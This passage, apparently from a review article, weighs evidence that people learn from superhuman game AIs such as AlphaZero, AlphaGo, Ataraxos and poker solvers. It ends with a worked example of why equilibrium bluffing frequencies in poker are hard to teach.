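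Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts as one observation, the standard error calculated from the published counts is about 0.3 or more. Even with that larger error, the gain would be unlikely to be due to chance alone.

It is less clear whether the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have just looked harder for strange moves after seeing the first solutions. The study had no comparison group. One that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

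This study still comes closest to passing all four tests. The grandmasters missed most of the ideas at first and described some as "not natural". They then studied AlphaZero's own continuations, and afterwards found more of its moves in new positions. The study didn't measure whether they went on to win more games.

They also learned without a verbal explanation. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the examples of a concept have in common. The method mainly helped by selecting which of AlphaZero's moves were worth studying.

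### Watching strong agents and using solvers

People can also learn from strong agents without any analysis of the network. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues as evidence that human Go players improved after seeing unconventional moves by the program AlphaGo. Like chess, Go has no hidden information, so a player who sees an unfamiliar move can at least study the same position the program used to choose it.

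Stratego players who faced Ataraxos noticed several habits that differ from human play. Sokota and colleagues report that the system puts valuable pieces near the front more often and hides its flag in the back corners, which people consider hard to defend. It also saves its scouts, pieces that can cross the board in one move, until late in the game. It uses some common human bluffs sparingly and tries others that people consider too risky. These observations show that Ataraxos plays differently from top players, but not that anyone has adopted its strategies successfully.

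Learning would be hard to measure from results like those in Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per side. Pim Niemeijer, the top-ranked player, first played 50 games against the policy network alone, winning 21, losing 26 and drawing 3. He then played 50 against the full system, which adds search, winning 14, losing 31 and drawing 5. He may have learned a good deal in the first series, but the results can't show this because the second opponent was stronger. His results against other people, before and after, would be a better measure.

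Poker players can study with solvers, programs that compute near-equilibrium strategies for chosen situations. Ganzfried and Chiswick say players can improve this way, but that it takes a lot of time and technical skill. The player must also specify which hands each side could hold at that point, and errors in these assumptions lead to bad advice.

A solver's output can also be hard to learn from even when it is right. In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) point out that a solver lists how often to take each action with each hand but doesn't show why it plays two similar hands differently. They fitted a decision tree to solutions from a commercial Texas hold'em solver, then looked for pairs of hands that the solver plays differently in the same public situation and turned the contrasts into written rules.

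They gave these rules to language models in eight configurations. The average distance between the models' action probabilities and the solver's fell from 0.211 to 0.100, and the models identified the solver's most frequent action 76.1% of the time, up from 57.2%. This shows that the rules contain usable information the models lacked. A gain in language models is only weak evidence that contrasting pairs also help people.

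None of these studies compares people who learn from explanations with people who spend the same time playing a strong agent or using a solver, so we can't say which works better. Researchers could test this in poker by giving one group the solver's tables, another the same tables with written contrasts, and a third only a strong opponent to practise against, then testing all three on new hands.

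### Why bluffing frequencies are hard to teach

A player can verify a deduction from one example, such as a Minesweeper position whose clues prove that a cell is a mine. One hand isn't enough to verify a bluffing frequency in poker, because betting and checking are each correct some of the time.

Ganzfried and Yusuf's game gives a simple example. The first player has a 10 or a 1, with equal probability, and the second always has a middling card. The pot is $1. In equilibrium, the first player always bets $3 with the 10 and bluffs for $3 with the 1 three times in four. The second player risks $3 to win $4 by calling, so calling breaks even when 3/7 of the bets are bluffs. Bluffing three times in four gives exactly this share:

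0.75 / (1 + 0.75) = 3/7.

The second player calls one time in four, which is the minimum defense frequency (MDF) for this bet. The table shows the first player's average winnings per hand, counting the pot as money to be won.

| How often the first player bluffs with the 1 | If the opponent calls one time in four | If the opponent adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $0.875 | $0.50 |
| 65% of the time | $0.875 | $0.825 |
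| 75% of the time | $0.875 | $0.875 |
| Always | $0.875 | $0.50 |

The first player wins the same amount against the equilibrium opponent at any bluffing rate, so practice doesn't show whether the rate is right. Watching a good player isn't much more informative, because the number of bluffs in 100 decisions with the 1 often falls anywhere from 66 to 84. In real poker, bluffers also usually don't have to show their cards when their opponent folds.

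The right frequency also depends on the rest of the strategy. When all ten cards are equally likely, a player holding the 1 in equilibrium bets $0.10, $0.60 or $1.80, with probabilities of 0.091, 0.266 and 0.643. The strong cards bet the same amounts, and the bluffing probabilities follow from those bets. For each strong card that bets b dollars into the $1 pot, the weak cards bluff for the same amount with a total probability of b / (b + 1). For the $0.60 bet, this is 0.375, made up of 0.266 from the 1 and 0.109 from the 2.

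A person could learn that formula more easily than the separate probabilities, and could use the second hand of a watch to randomize. But they would still have to decide which hands to bluff with, and changing one part of the strategy changes the value of the others. Wang and colleagues note that a player may check a stronger hand and bet a weaker one, because the player has less to lose by bluffing with the weaker hand and needs to include some bluffs among the bets.

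Whether a lesson on bluffing appears to work therefore depends on the opponent used to test it. In the $3 example, someone who went from never bluffing to bluffing three times in four would gain nothing against the equilibrium opponent, but $0.375 per hand against one who adapts.
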